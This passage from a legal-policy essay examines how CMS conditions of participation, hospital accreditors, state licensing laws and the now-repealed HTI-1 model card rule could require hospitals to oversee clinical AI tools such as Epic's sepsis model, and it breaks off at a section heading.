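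The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down in 2020 in *Merck & Co. v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*. Judge Millett wrote that a rule based on these powers needs "an actual and discernible nexus" to the conduct or management of the programs. The department could not, for example, ban vending machines at every business that employs a Medicare patient just because healthier workers would cost Medicare less.

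The price rule failed this test for several reasons. Hardly anyone in Medicare or Medicaid paid the list price, and the department admitted that high list prices might scare patients away from seeing a doctor. The advertisements also targeted the general public. And if a possible saving were enough, the department could claim power over almost anything a drug company did, including setting salaries. Millett applied Chevron, so the department lost even with deference, and it would have no better chance today.

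For AI, the case matters most if CMS tries to regulate developers. Suppose CMS used its administrative powers to make Epic publish the accuracy of its sepsis model, on the theory that better-informed hospitals would save Medicare money. Epic could reply, as the drug companies did, that it does not participate directly in the program and that the saving is speculative. This objection is much weaker against the sample requirement, because hospitals do participate and the catch-all concerns the safety of their own patients. CMS should still justify each duty by patient safety and treat any saving as secondary.

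### A proposed ban on treatments for minors

CMS is now testing how far the hospital catch-all extends. On December 19, 2025, in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Condition of Participation*, it proposed to prohibit hospitals from providing certain medical treatments for gender transition, which it calls "sex-rejecting procedures," to children. The proposal cites children's health and safety, and the comment period closed on February 17, 2026.

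The American Hospital Association objected to using a Medicare condition to ban the treatments, but took no position on the treatments themselves. It reviewed the conditions back to 1965 and found none that had barred or required a particular treatment for a particular diagnosis. The nearest attempt was a 2011 proposal to require hospitals to offer all patients a flu shot, which CMS never finalized. The association warned that if CMS adopted this condition, a later administration could use the same power to require the procedures this administration wants to ban.

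The association also relied on section 1395. In *Goodman v. Sullivan* (1989), a federal appeals court described the section's ban as covering federal action that directs or prohibits a treatment, favors one procedure over another, or influences the judgment of medical professionals. CMS answers that the procedures are not health care, so banning them does not regulate medicine. The association called this circular, because an agency could escape section 1395 by declaring that whatever it disliked was not medicine. America's Essential Hospitals (2026), which represents another group of hospitals, likewise told CMS to keep the conditions to core standards of care and patient safety.

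In August 2026 HHS finalized a separate rule, *Prohibition on Federal Medicaid and CHIP Funding for Sex Rejecting Procedures*, which stops federal Medicaid and children's insurance money from paying for the procedures. HHS was still considering the hospital condition in mid-August, according to the Groom Law Group's *CMS finalizes rule ending federal Medicaid and CHIP funding for pediatric gender* (2026).

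In their objection, the hospitals say the conditions should set out the processes and structures a hospital needs for safe care and leave the choice of treatment to clinicians. Anyone drafting an AI condition can use this standard. A condition that required a program would meet it, but one that required doctors to act on every sepsis alert, or barred them from using a particular model, would not.

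The association quotes four principles that CMS adopted when it rewrote the conditions in 1986. A condition should be necessary to protect patients, have clear authority in the statute, avoid overlap with other government rules, and leave hospitals as much flexibility as possible. A court would not enforce these principles as law, but if CMS departed from them without explanation, a challenger could call the new rule arbitrary.

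### Programs that hospitals already run

Two existing conditions contain most of the sample requirement in another form. One requires each hospital to run a "hospital-wide, data-driven" program to assess and improve its quality of care. The hospital has to track medical errors and harm to patients, look for the causes and act on what it finds, and its governing body is responsible for the program. The condition does not specify which errors count, so the program ought to cover sepsis cases already if the hospital misses them because the alert threshold is set too high.

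The other condition is about antibiotics. Overuse breeds resistant bacteria, so hospitals run "antibiotic stewardship" programs to make sure doctors prescribe the drugs only when patients need them. In June 2016, CMS proposed to require these programs, and hospitals would have to designate a leader for each (American Hospital Association, *Proposed rule would update Medicare Medicaid CoPs hospitals and CAHs*, 2016).

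The association mostly supported the 2016 proposal, in contrast to its 2026 letter. It asked that critical access hospitals get technical help and at least a year to comply, and that CMS check for overlap with other rules. CMS issued the final version in September 2019, more than three years after the proposal.

Under the final rule, the hospital's governing body takes the advice of the medical and pharmacy leadership and appoints a leader qualified by education, training or experience. The leader runs the program, keeps its records and trains the staff, including physicians and contractors. The hospital must also track its antibiotic use and document any improvement.

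Prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, so the rule could have conflicted with section 1395. Some commenters feared that it would dictate how doctors treat Lyme disease. CMS replied that it had deliberately made the rule flexible. A hospital must follow nationally recognized guidelines, but it chooses which ones, and the condition does not specify what a doctor must prescribe for any infection.

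### The sample requirement as a hospital condition

CMS does not appear to have proposed a condition of participation on AI. If it did, it could copy much of the structure of the stewardship rule. A hypothetical draft might require any hospital that uses AI tools in patient care to run a hospital-wide program for overseeing them, on these terms:

1. The governing body appoints a qualified person to lead the program. The leader may have other duties and may serve more than one hospital.
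2. The hospital keeps a current list of the AI tools it uses in diagnosis, treatment or monitoring, with the version of each.
3. Before it relies on a tool, and at intervals that it sets, the hospital checks how well the tool works on its own patients. It chooses the method from recognized guidance and may pool data with similar hospitals.
4. The hospital trains the staff who use a tool in what the tool is for and how it tends to fail.
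5. The hospital records incidents in which a tool may have contributed to harm or a near miss, and reviews them in its quality program.
6. Nothing in the condition requires or forbids a diagnosis or treatment, or obliges a clinician to follow a tool's output.

The opening limits the program to hospitals that use AI, as the existing condition on surgery applies only "if the hospital provides surgical services". The words "in patient care" narrow the sample requirement, which otherwise covers every AI tool an organization uses. Without them, a court could strike down the inventory for including billing and hiring software. The statute defines critical access hospitals separately, so CMS would have to write a parallel condition for them, as it did for stewardship.

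The draft as a whole starts from a good position under the legal test that follows from Loper Bright, because the catch-all is a delegation on a named subject and the closest Supreme Court precedent favors the agency. If a judge found no delegation and looked for the best reading of the statute instead, CMS could point to six decades of conditions on staff qualifications, written procedures and committees, but not to any long practice of regulating AI.

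The program is also unlikely to raise a major question if its cost is moderate. The nursing home staffing rule came to about $43 billion. For an AI condition to cost that much across 5,000 hospitals, roughly the number of organizations in the American Hospital Association, each would have to spend $8.6 million. Most of the duties would cost far less, though a big hospital could spend a lot if a rule required it to test many tools with expensive methods.

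CMS would have to use notice and comment. Medicare's own procedural law requires a regulation for any policy that changes a substantive legal standard on payment, benefits or who may provide services. In *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the department could not avoid this requirement by calling a policy interpretive. A memo to inspectors that imposed the five duties would therefore be easy to challenge. A memo reminding inspectors that a hospital's quality program should cover harm from software would be safer, because it would only apply an existing duty.

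### Where each duty is vulnerable

**The named officer.** Section 1395 bars federal control over the selection, tenure and pay of a hospital's officers, and a challenger would cite it first. But CMS already makes hospitals appoint leaders for infection control and antibiotic stewardship, and the Supreme Court refused to read the ban broadly in the vaccine case. The draft lets the hospital choose the person. CMS would be more open to challenge if it reserved a right to approve the appointment, set a salary or required a full-time post.

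Small rural hospitals have a further argument, because the statute requires the Secretary to consider the technical staff and training available locally when applying personnel requirements under the catch-all to those with 50 beds or fewer. It also requires regulations that let such a hospital stay in Medicare while it tries in good faith to comply. A condition requiring an AI specialist in every rural county would conflict with these provisions, so the draft allows hospitals to share a leader.

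If the inventory is limited to AI tools used in patient care, the remaining objection is that a list doesn't make anyone safer. CMS can answer this fairly well by pointing to Epic's sepsis model, whose first version stayed in use for years after Epic replaced it. A hospital that doesn't know which version it has can't tell which test results apply. The harder problem is deciding what counts as an AI tool. If the definition covered every formula in the electronic record, hospitals could argue that CMS had never weighed the cost.

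A challenger would focus most on the local testing requirement, on both legal and evidentiary grounds. Legally, testing resembles the administrative items on the statutory list less than record-keeping does, so it is the duty most vulnerable if a court adopts Justice Thomas's reading. CMS would answer that the quality program already requires hospitals to measure their own performance with data.

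Section 1395 also limits how CMS can write the duty. If the agency required a sepsis model to catch, say, 80% of cases before a hospital could use it, it would be deciding which diagnostic aids doctors may have. That comes close to favoring one procedure over another. The draft requires the hospital to test the tool but lets the hospital decide whether to use it, so a hospital could keep using a model it found to work poorly. Patients lose some protection, but the quality program would still require the hospital to deal with any harm it found.

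There is less evidence for this duty than for the others. CMS would have to show that pooling makes up for the small number of sepsis cases at small hospitals, or exempt the smallest hospitals. It would also need to explain what "recognized guidance" means for AI, where guidance is much newer than for antibiotics.

**Staff training** is the safest of the five. *Biden v. Missouri* cites infection control training as an example of what the Secretary properly requires, and the Iowa court also treated training as permitted. But a federal syllabus that taught doctors when to override a sepsis score might count as influencing their medical judgment. CMS can leave the syllabus to the hospital, as it does for antibiotics.

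Hospitals already track errors and harm, so they would object to a requirement for AI incident records mainly as duplicative and vague. The Food and Drug Administration separately collects reports on medical devices, including some software, and CMS's own 1986 principles discourage overlap. Deciding when an AI tool "contributed" to harm is also hard. If a nurse overlooks a correct alert on a night with dozens of false ones, the fault could lie with the model, the alert setting or the staffing. The draft would require a record whenever a tool *may* have contributed, so the cause need not be settled first, but this will produce more paperwork.

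The records would stay in the hospital, where inspectors could read them. CMS could ask hospitals to submit them, since one condition already requires hospitals to report data on respiratory illnesses. The American Hospital Association opposed that condition in 2024 as part of a "troubling trend" of using conditions for goals with no clear link to hospital safety. It would probably object to a national AI incident database for the same reason, and its objection would be stronger if the data mainly served research or policy.

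### Losing Medicare payment

CMS's ultimate sanction is to end a hospital's Medicare agreement. This is severe because participation is "technically voluntary, but practically compelled", according to *CMS vaccine mandate upheld*, a client note on JD Supra.

A plan of correction is enough for a minor violation. If a hospital fails a whole condition, CMS typically starts a 90-day countdown to termination from Medicare, which it shortens to 23 days when patients are in immediate danger. The hospital can stop the countdown by fixing the problem and passing another inspection.

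Nearly all hospitals do so, which is one reason CMS seldom ends an agreement. The other is that termination can hurt the patients whom the conditions protect. A hospital without Medicare may have to close wards or shut down, and in a rural area the next one may be an hour away. CMS also has few smaller penalties for hospitals. It can fine a nursing home for breaking its requirements or refuse to pay for new residents, but it has no general power to fine a hospital for failing a condition of participation.

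This would affect the AI duties unevenly. A hospital that knew its sepsis model was missing patients and did nothing could face a credible threat of termination. No one would expect CMS to cut off a hospital over an incomplete inventory or a few nurses who had missed their training. For those lapses, the pressure to comply would come from the written citation, the plan of correction and the return visit. These steps depend on inspectors knowing enough about AI to notice the problem, and at most hospitals the regular inspector works for a private accreditor.

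## Hospital accreditation and state licences

Most hospitals pay private accreditors to inspect them because Medicare accepts the results. The 1965 law that created Medicare accepted Joint Commission accreditation as proof that a hospital met nearly all of Medicare's health and safety requirements, and it barred the Health Secretary from setting requirements higher than the commission's own. Congress removed that limit in 1972. In 2008 it made the commission apply for federal approval, as its competitors already had to.

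Under section 1865 of the Social Security Act, an accreditor submits its standards and inspection methods to CMS, which can approve them for up to six years. If accreditation by an approved accreditor shows that a hospital meets or exceeds Medicare's conditions, CMS must treat the conditions as met, which gives the hospital deemed status. CMS (2026) reports that there are nine approved accreditors, which together inspect more than 9,000 health care providers a year. None of them can give a nursing home deemed status, because Congress reserved those inspections for the states. An AI standard that spread through accreditation would therefore not reach nursing homes.

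### When an accreditor requires more than Medicare

The words "or exceeds" allow an accreditor to add its own standards. Suppose the Joint Commission added the sample requirement and a hospital refused to keep an inventory of its AI tools. The commission could cite the hospital, demand a correction and eventually withdraw its accreditation. The hospital would lose deemed status but could stay in Medicare. In a June memo, CMS (2026) reminded state inspectors that accreditation "is voluntary and is not required for Medicare participation". The hospital could switch to another accreditor or ask the state agency to inspect it. State inspectors would check only Medicare's conditions, none of which mentions an AI inventory. CMS would have to adopt a condition itself to make the inventory a federal requirement.

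Sometimes one failure breaks both sets of rules. For example, a hospital that ignored evidence of missed sepsis cases might violate both the accreditor's AI standard and Medicare's condition on quality programs. CMS could then act on the Medicare violation.

Private standards have an advantage over federal ones because neither the wording of the Medicare catch-all nor section 1395 limits them. An accreditor can therefore set a standard for billing or scheduling software. A hospital that objects also can't sue the accreditor under the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers only government agencies.

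### The June 2026 rule on accreditors

CMS has long doubted that accreditors inspect as strictly as the states do, and it explains why in *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts* (2026), a final rule that takes effect on June 16, 2027. Between fiscal years 2017 and 2019, state inspectors went back to accredited hospitals for 363 check-up surveys. They found 185 violations serious enough to breach a whole Medicare condition, and in 158 instances the accreditor had missed a comparable problem. Some of those problems may have arisen between the two visits, but probably not most. Accreditors had decades of practice with these conditions and still missed problems, so they may well struggle at first to inspect something as new as AI oversight.

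The rule makes four main changes.

Accreditors must use the wording of Medicare's conditions as their minimum standards. Until now they could write their own versions if CMS found them comparable, but CMS sent back all 22 applications it received between 2017 and September 2021 because the standards fell short.

Each accreditor must give CMS a crosswalk, a table that sets Medicare's conditions beside the accreditor's own standards and marks every standard that goes further. In CMS's example, Medicare requires a hospital to make sure its staff have the licenses they need. The accreditor copies that requirement as one standard and adds a second, that the hospital must verify credentials before hiring anyone.

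An AI standard would appear in the crosswalk as one of these additions. When a commenter asked how the rule would work for types of provider that have no Medicare condition on infection control, CMS replied that accreditors may set standards where it has none. It reviews the additions only to make sure they don't conflict with the conditions. The crosswalk would show that the AI standard came from the accreditor, which could encourage a reluctant hospital to look for a different one. Hospitals may not see the crosswalk, however, because CMS encouraged accreditors to publish their standards but did not require it.

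**Joint surveys.** State inspectors used to re-inspect a sample of hospitals after the accreditor had left. Under the new rule, they will observe the accreditor's inspection instead, according to the American Hospital Association's summary. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) will score how far the inspection departs from what CMS expects. An accreditor with a poor score must submit a correction plan, which CMS can make public. Asking careful questions about a sepsis model would probably do little to improve that score, so accreditors may prefer to use their limited time at the hospital to check Medicare's own conditions.

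Some accreditors sell practice inspections to the hospitals they later judge. To limit conflicts of interest, the rule bans this paid consulting before a hospital's first survey, in the 12 months before each later survey, and in response to a complaint that the accreditor received. Accreditors must keep their consulting and inspection staff separate. Inspectors must stay away from any facility in which they or their close relatives have had an interest in the past two years.

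CMS's limits on consulting by accreditors matter for AI because an accreditor could profit both from writing a demanding standard and from coaching hospitals to meet it. A paid mock survey for an AI standard would fall under the ban if the standard were part of accreditation. A separate AI certificate probably would not, since CMS defines consulting mainly as mock surveys and advice given before the actual survey. Free general education about a standard is legal at any time.

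### The Joint Commission's AI guidance and certificate

The Joint Commission has so far kept AI out of its accreditation standards and instead offered guidance and a voluntary certificate. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include health systems and technology companies. The Joint Commission (2025) said the work would reach more than 80% of US health care organizations and programs. That September, the partners published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which is written for deployers and expressly does not cover how developers should build AI tools.

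The guidance covers most of the sample requirement:

| Duty | Recommendation in the 2025 guidance |
|---|---|
| Named officer | One or more people with technical expertise, ideally in AI, lead its use, and the board gets regular updates |
| Inventory | No separate heading, though oversight extends to both purchased and in-house tools |
| Local testing | The hospital asks vendors how they tested a tool, tests it on local data and keeps checking it, more often if it affects care directly |
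| Staff training | Clinicians and staff get training for their own roles and guidance on each tool |
| Incident records | The hospital logs AI incidents in its existing safety system and can share them anonymously with an independent body |

It also goes further than the hypothetical Medicare condition, with recommendations on privacy, bias and telling patients about AI. It covers administrative tools too, including those for medical coding and insurance approvals.

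The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend local testing but allow a hospital to get its monitoring from the vendor, for example through a dashboard built into the electronic record. A small hospital could then check its sepsis model with Epic's software at little cost, but it would depend on Epic for evidence about Epic's own product.

Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, point to other gaps in the guidance. It recommends telling patients about AI "when appropriate" and getting consent "where and when relevant", but does not say whether every radiology report needs a notice. This wording may be adequate for advice, but it is too vague for an inspector to check whether a hospital has complied.

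The certificate followed in June 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, any health care organization can apply, including one that the commission does not accredit. Applicants must show how they:

- govern their use of AI
- manage data
- reduce risk and bias
- monitor and validate the performance of their tools
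- inform patients and train staff.

CHAI published playbooks to help applicants prepare, on topics such as oversight committees and the supervision of outside vendors, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The certificate covers the organization, not its products, so a certified hospital could still be running a poor sepsis model, as long as it had a sound process for detecting the problem. The certificate also does not confer deemed status.

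For many hospitals, the work required for the certificate is likely to matter more than the fee, which Fierce Healthcare did not report. That work may include hiring experts, testing tools and monitoring their performance for years. Palmieri and colleagues cite a survey in which 61% of hospitals that used AI had checked its accuracy on their own data and only 44% had checked it for bias. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and the commentary expresses doubt that many of them could carry out an independent bias audit. Olsen (2026) reports in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* that Joint Commission leaders say they designed the program for small rural clinics as well as large systems.

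Hackensack Meridian Health, the biggest health network in New Jersey, announced on July 29 that it was the first to earn the Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification (Hackensack Meridian Health, 2026). It said that it evaluates and monitors its AI tools, trains staff for their particular roles and teaches them about AI in general. The announcement contains no figures on how well any tool works. The network's medical informatics chief said it had been refining its oversight of AI for years (Hughes, 2026), so the certificate may have recognized good practices more than it created them. A hospital that had to change something to qualify would be a better test of whether certification improves oversight.

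### The URAC and radiology programs

URAC, best known for accrediting pharmacies and health plans, runs a rival program. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes going through it and calls it health care's first AI accreditation. The program has separate tracks for organizations that use AI and those that develop it, while the Joint Commission certifies only users. A hospital that earned URAC's AI accreditation would gain no standing with Medicare. URAC has more influence over health plans, because many states accept its general accreditation when they license insurers or the companies that review claims for them.

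The American College of Radiology, the main professional body for US radiologists, started an AI recognition scheme for imaging sites in 2024. To take part, a site sets up a governance group, keeps an inventory of its algorithms and monitors how they perform. The college also runs a registry where sites can compare their AI results with those of other sites. Such a registry could help small hospitals, which have too few cases to learn much from local testing.

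Medicare's accreditation requirement is stricter for outpatient imaging centers than for hospitals. Since 2012, Medicare has paid these centers for advanced scans such as MRI and CT only if an approved body accredits them, and they cannot choose a state inspection instead, as hospitals can. The American College of Radiology is one of the approved bodies. If the college required AI oversight for accreditation, a center that objected would have to find another accreditor or give up Medicare payment for those scans. The June 2026 rule would not affect such a standard, because it does not cover accreditors of imaging suppliers.

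### Can a voluntary certificate become compulsory?

Hospitals might have to follow a voluntary standard if enough of the organizations they depend on demanded it. The most direct way would be for the Joint Commission to add its AI guidance to its accreditation standards. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expected the guidance to shape future accreditation, and Palmieri and colleagues noted that the commission had not "(yet)" added it to the standards. Palmieri and colleagues describe accreditation as a precondition for billing public and private insurers, but this is overstated for Medicare, because a hospital can use a state inspection instead. Even so, changing accreditors takes time and money, and few hospitals would do it to avoid appointing an AI officer, though they would be more likely to do it to avoid expensive testing.

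Political opposition could also slow this down. Palmieri and colleagues report that the Trump administration opposes CHAI's plan for a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms. The worry is that a coalition with so many industry members could entrench the biggest vendors and become an unofficial regulator. CMS reviews changes to accreditors' standards, so it might be skeptical of a change based on CHAI's playbooks, although it describes that review as a check for conflicts with Medicare's conditions.

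Pressure from insurers and purchasers is still mostly a prediction, since no major health insurer, employer group or malpractice insurer appears to require an AI certificate. An earlier campaign suggests that purchasers acting alone may not achieve much. From the early 2000s the Leapfrog Group, an alliance of large employers, pressed hospitals to have doctors order drugs by computer, which prevents some errors. Most hospitals made the change only after Congress began paying them to adopt electronic records in 2009.

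Courts are more likely to make the guidance matter. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player lost a leg after the hospital failed to act on signs that his cast was cutting off the blood supply. The Illinois Supreme Court let the jury consider accreditation standards, state licensing rules and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence, though not conclusive proof, of what a careful hospital would do.

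A patient harmed by a missed sepsis alert could use the AI guidance in the same way. The patient would still have to show that the hospital's lapse caused the harm, for example that local testing would have led it to set the alert to trigger at a lower score. Palmieri and colleagues add that a doctor could cite the guidance to shift blame to the hospital, and that courts may expect less of a hospital with few resources. The risk of such claims gives hospitals a reason to follow the guidance, but much less reason to pay for the certificate, since they can test their tools without it.

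### State licenses

A hospital can leave its accreditor and, in principle, Medicare, but it can't legally operate without a state license. Doctors, nurses and health insurers also need state licenses. State agencies can usually impose penalties short of closure too, such as fines or limits on a license. CMS mostly lacks such penalties for hospitals.

Loper Bright does not govern these agencies when they apply state law. The Supreme Court was interpreting the federal Administrative Procedure Act, and each state decides how far its courts defer to its agencies. Florida's voters banned deference in a 2018 constitutional amendment. California's courts weigh an agency's interpretation according to the circumstances, much as federal courts do under Skidmore, and defer more to rules made under power the legislature has delegated.

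Ohio's leading case on judicial deference to agencies concerns a requirement to name a responsible person. State law required engineering firms to designate a full-time manager in charge of their engineering work. The licensing board turned down a firm called TWISM because its manager was an independent contractor rather than an employee. In 2022 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled for the firm, holding that judges never have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute and that the engineering statute did not exclude contractors. An Ohio agency that required hospitals to name an AI officer would need to find support in the statute's text for each detail of that requirement.

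A legislature can avoid most of this uncertainty by writing the AI duty into the licensing law. California did so in two laws that took effect in January 2025. Senate Bill 1120 applies to health insurers that use AI to help decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The tool must take account of the patient's medical history and may not rely only on group data. Only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may deny care as unnecessary. The insurer must also review the tool's performance periodically, describe its oversight in written policies and open the tool to state inspection. The Department of Managed Health Care, which licenses most of the state's health plans, can fine a plan that breaks these rules, or suspend or revoke its license.

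That law comes close to the sample requirement on testing, though it doesn't require a named AI officer or training. California's law for hospitals and doctors, Assembly Bill 3030, is much narrower. If they use generative AI to write to patients about their health, they must say so in the message and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. The state can enforce this through a hospital's license, and the medical boards can enforce it against doctors. The law doesn't cover Epic's sepsis model, which produces a score for staff and sends nothing to patients.

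Insurance regulators in other states have relied more on guidance. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates state regulators, adopted a model bulletin that calls on insurers to keep a written program for overseeing AI, including testing, management accountability and checks on vendors. About half the states have issued a version of it. The bulletin creates few new legal duties, but the regulator that issues it also examines the insurer's records and controls its license, so insurers have good reason to comply. Federal efforts to override state AI laws may threaten some of these duties.

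Clinicians' individual licenses are suitable for enforcing only some of the five duties. A medical board can discipline a doctor who signs an AI-written note without reading it, and it can require AI courses as part of continuing education. But doctors usually don't choose the hospital's sepsis model, set its alert threshold or keep the list of AI tools. If a state enforced local testing through doctors' licenses, it would penalize doctors for their employers' decisions.

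## The federal disclosure rule for makers of hospital software

A hospital can test a sepsis model on its own patients, but it depends on the developer to tell it which patients' data the model was built on and how the model performed elsewhere. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required many developers to give their customers this information. The government has now repealed that requirement, so from December 28, 2026, hospitals will have to get the information some other way or do without it.

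### How the disclosure rule works

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs a certification program for electronic health records. Developers don't have to certify their software, but hospitals that use uncertified records can lose some of their Medicare payment. The office, then called ASTP/ONC, reported that 96% of hospitals had a certified record in 2021 (ASTP/ONC, 2025). A developer that wants to sell to hospitals therefore has little choice. ONC has no general power over AI companies, and its influence over these developers depends on Medicare payments to their customers.

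ONC (2024) added the disclosure duty to the program in a rule known as HTI-1. The duty covers predictive tools, which learn patterns from past data and use them to score or classify new patients. For each predictive tool it supplies, a developer must give users 31 facts, often called a "model card". Users must be able to read them in plain language, on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The regulation sorts the facts into nine groups:

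| Subject | Facts | What a hospital could learn about a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | Who built it, who paid for it and what the score means |
| Purpose | 4 | Which patients and staff the developer had in mind |
| Limits | 2 | Known risks, and patients or settings to avoid |
| Training data | 4 | How far the training patients resemble the hospital's own, and whether the model uses race, sex or age |
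| Fairness | 2 | What the developer did to find and reduce bias |
| Outside validation | 4 | Who tested the model on other patients, and where |
| Performance | 5 | How accurate and fair it was in those tests |
| Monitoring | 4 | How anyone checks its accuracy and fairness over time, including on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer revises it and corrects problems |

Developers must also analyze their predictive tools for risks such as unreliable or unfair predictions, take steps to reduce those risks, and publish a summary of this work.

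Under the rule, a developer can mark the facts on outside validation as unavailable, so it never has to commission an independent test. It must disclose whether the model uses demographic, social and certain health-assessment data, but it doesn't have to list every other input. A hospital would not necessarily have learned from these disclosures that the first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as an input.

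The duty is also limited to tools that a developer supplies as part of its certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. A hospital that buys an alert from another company and connects it to its records may get none of the 31 facts. ONC considered requiring the software to show when another company's facts were missing, but dropped the idea, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*.

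### Epic's sepsis model before the rule

The best-known test of a hospital prediction tool predates all of these duties. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran the first version of Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%.

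Epic's sepsis model ranked a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure in Epic's own documents was between 76% and 83%. At an alert score of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 18% of all stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model caught 183 patients with sepsis, or 7% of the cases, whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the group an alert could help most.

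Epic objected that the researchers had not first tuned the model to Michigan's patients, as a hospital should before using it. But hundreds of hospitals were already using the model, and many lacked the staff to tune or test it.

Epic released the improved second version in 2022. No federal disclosure rule prompted the redesign, because ONC did not propose HTI-1 until April 2023. The rule might not have exposed the problem, since Epic could have put its own, more flattering numbers in the model card. Michigan found the problem because it had researchers who could run a large test. Epic's figures still helped, because the researchers could compare them with their own results and see that the model was doing much worse than Epic had said.

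### The repeal

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revising seven. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, removed only 14, revised seven and left 39 unchanged, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The decision support criterion, one of the seven revised, stays in the program without the 31 facts or the duty to manage risks. ONC published the rule on October 28, 2026, and most of it, including this change, takes effect on December 28, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review of the rule by GAO, Congress's audit office. A few other provisions take effect on January 1, 2027.

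ONC estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. That is the present value, at a 7% discount rate, of saving about $108 million a year forever. The estimate covers the whole rule, so it doesn't measure how much developers were spending on model cards.

In the proposal, ASTP/ONC argued mainly that nobody was using the information. Developers had told the office that most clinicians lacked the time or training to use it. The office knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or edited any of the 31 facts, or that a hospital had dropped a bad algorithm because of them. When it adopted HTI-1, the office had predicted that better sepsis models alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now concluded that the rule's benefits were not appearing.

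This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Hospitals had no duty to report whether they read the disclosures, which had been available for less than a year when ONC proposed to drop them. The claim about clinicians came from a trade association of the companies that had to write the model cards. ONC's $3 billion prediction also had little direct evidence behind it, so the value of the disclosures is largely unknown.

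Nonalgorithmic's blog essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of the public comments on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some commenters pointed out that bedside nurses and doctors were never the main readers of model cards. The people who need the cards are those who buy AI tools for a hospital, decide whether to switch them on and investigate when something goes wrong. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide for academic medical centers, supports this view by calling HTI-1 the federal regulation that those centers' AI governance programs encounter most often in clinical work.

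ONC's complaint about uneven treatment is harder to answer. Makers of certified health record software had to disclose and manage risks, while other technology companies selling similar tools to the same hospitals did not. The office acknowledged that limits on its authority kept it from treating them alike. It could remove the requirements for everyone but could not extend them to companies that never sought certification. Any agency that uses an older power to regulate AI developers can easily run into this problem.

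The office also cited a change in presidential policy. HTI-1 had referred to President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked that order and, in an order of his own, called for agencies to review actions taken under it. ONC admitted, though, that it had proposed the disclosures more than six months before Biden signed the order. In the final rule, according to Nonalgorithmic, ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but said that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal anti-discrimination rule. But many of the prediction tools built into health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

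### Vetting a sepsis alert

Suppose the company that supplies a 100-bed hospital's records software offers it a sepsis alert. The hospital runs the model for six months without showing the alerts to staff, and treats 50 patients with sepsis in that time. The model flags 30 of them, or 60%.

The disclosures let the hospital start assessing the model before the test begins. For example, its AI committee reads that the developer did not design the model for women in labor, and leaves the model off in the maternity ward. The committee also reads that the training patients came from large academic hospitals. It expects less accurate alerts as a result, since Mass General Brigham's model also seemed to perform worse at its two small hospitals. The developer reports that the model caught 62% of cases elsewhere at the same alert score.

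The hospital's own result of 60% fits that figure, although with only 50 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 46% and 72%. If the model had caught only 15 of the 50, the plausible range would be about 19% to 44%, well below the developer's claim. The hospital could then ask whether its laboratory results were reaching the model late or whether the model had never suited its patients.

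Without the disclosures, the hospital can run the same test and get the same 60%, but it has less to compare that result with. A result of 30% might be the model's normal performance or a sign that someone connected it wrongly. The committee might also turn on the alert in the maternity ward because no one had warned against using it there.

Bias is even harder to check locally. If ten of the 50 patients are Black and the model catches six, its true detection rate for Black patients could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%, so the hospital could not tell a fair model from a badly biased one. The developer may have data on thousands of Black patients, but if it doesn't share its results, a hospital of this size has almost no evidence except published studies.

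Such studies exist for a widely used product like Epic's, and its disclosures may also continue for a while. *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yeşil, 2026) says Epic has promised to keep providing them voluntarily, but gives no source. If so, Epic's customers may notice little change at first. They would still lose the federal guarantee, and Epic could later leave out an unflattering figure without risking its certification.

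Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. This could improve on the federal rule, because a contract can also cover tools from uncertified companies. It works best for buyers with bargaining power, such as Medicare. In its pilot program for AI-assisted approval of treatments, Medicare demanded corrections from four of its six vendors within three months, over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. A 100-bed hospital has far less influence over the company that supplies its records software, and Epic, Oracle Health and Meditech supply most of that market.

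CMS could help by requiring hospitals, under the hypothetical Medicare condition on AI, to request the developer's test results before relying on a tool and to keep the response. Developers could still refuse, but they would find the same request from thousands of hospitals harder to ignore than a request from one.

### How many hospitals test their tools

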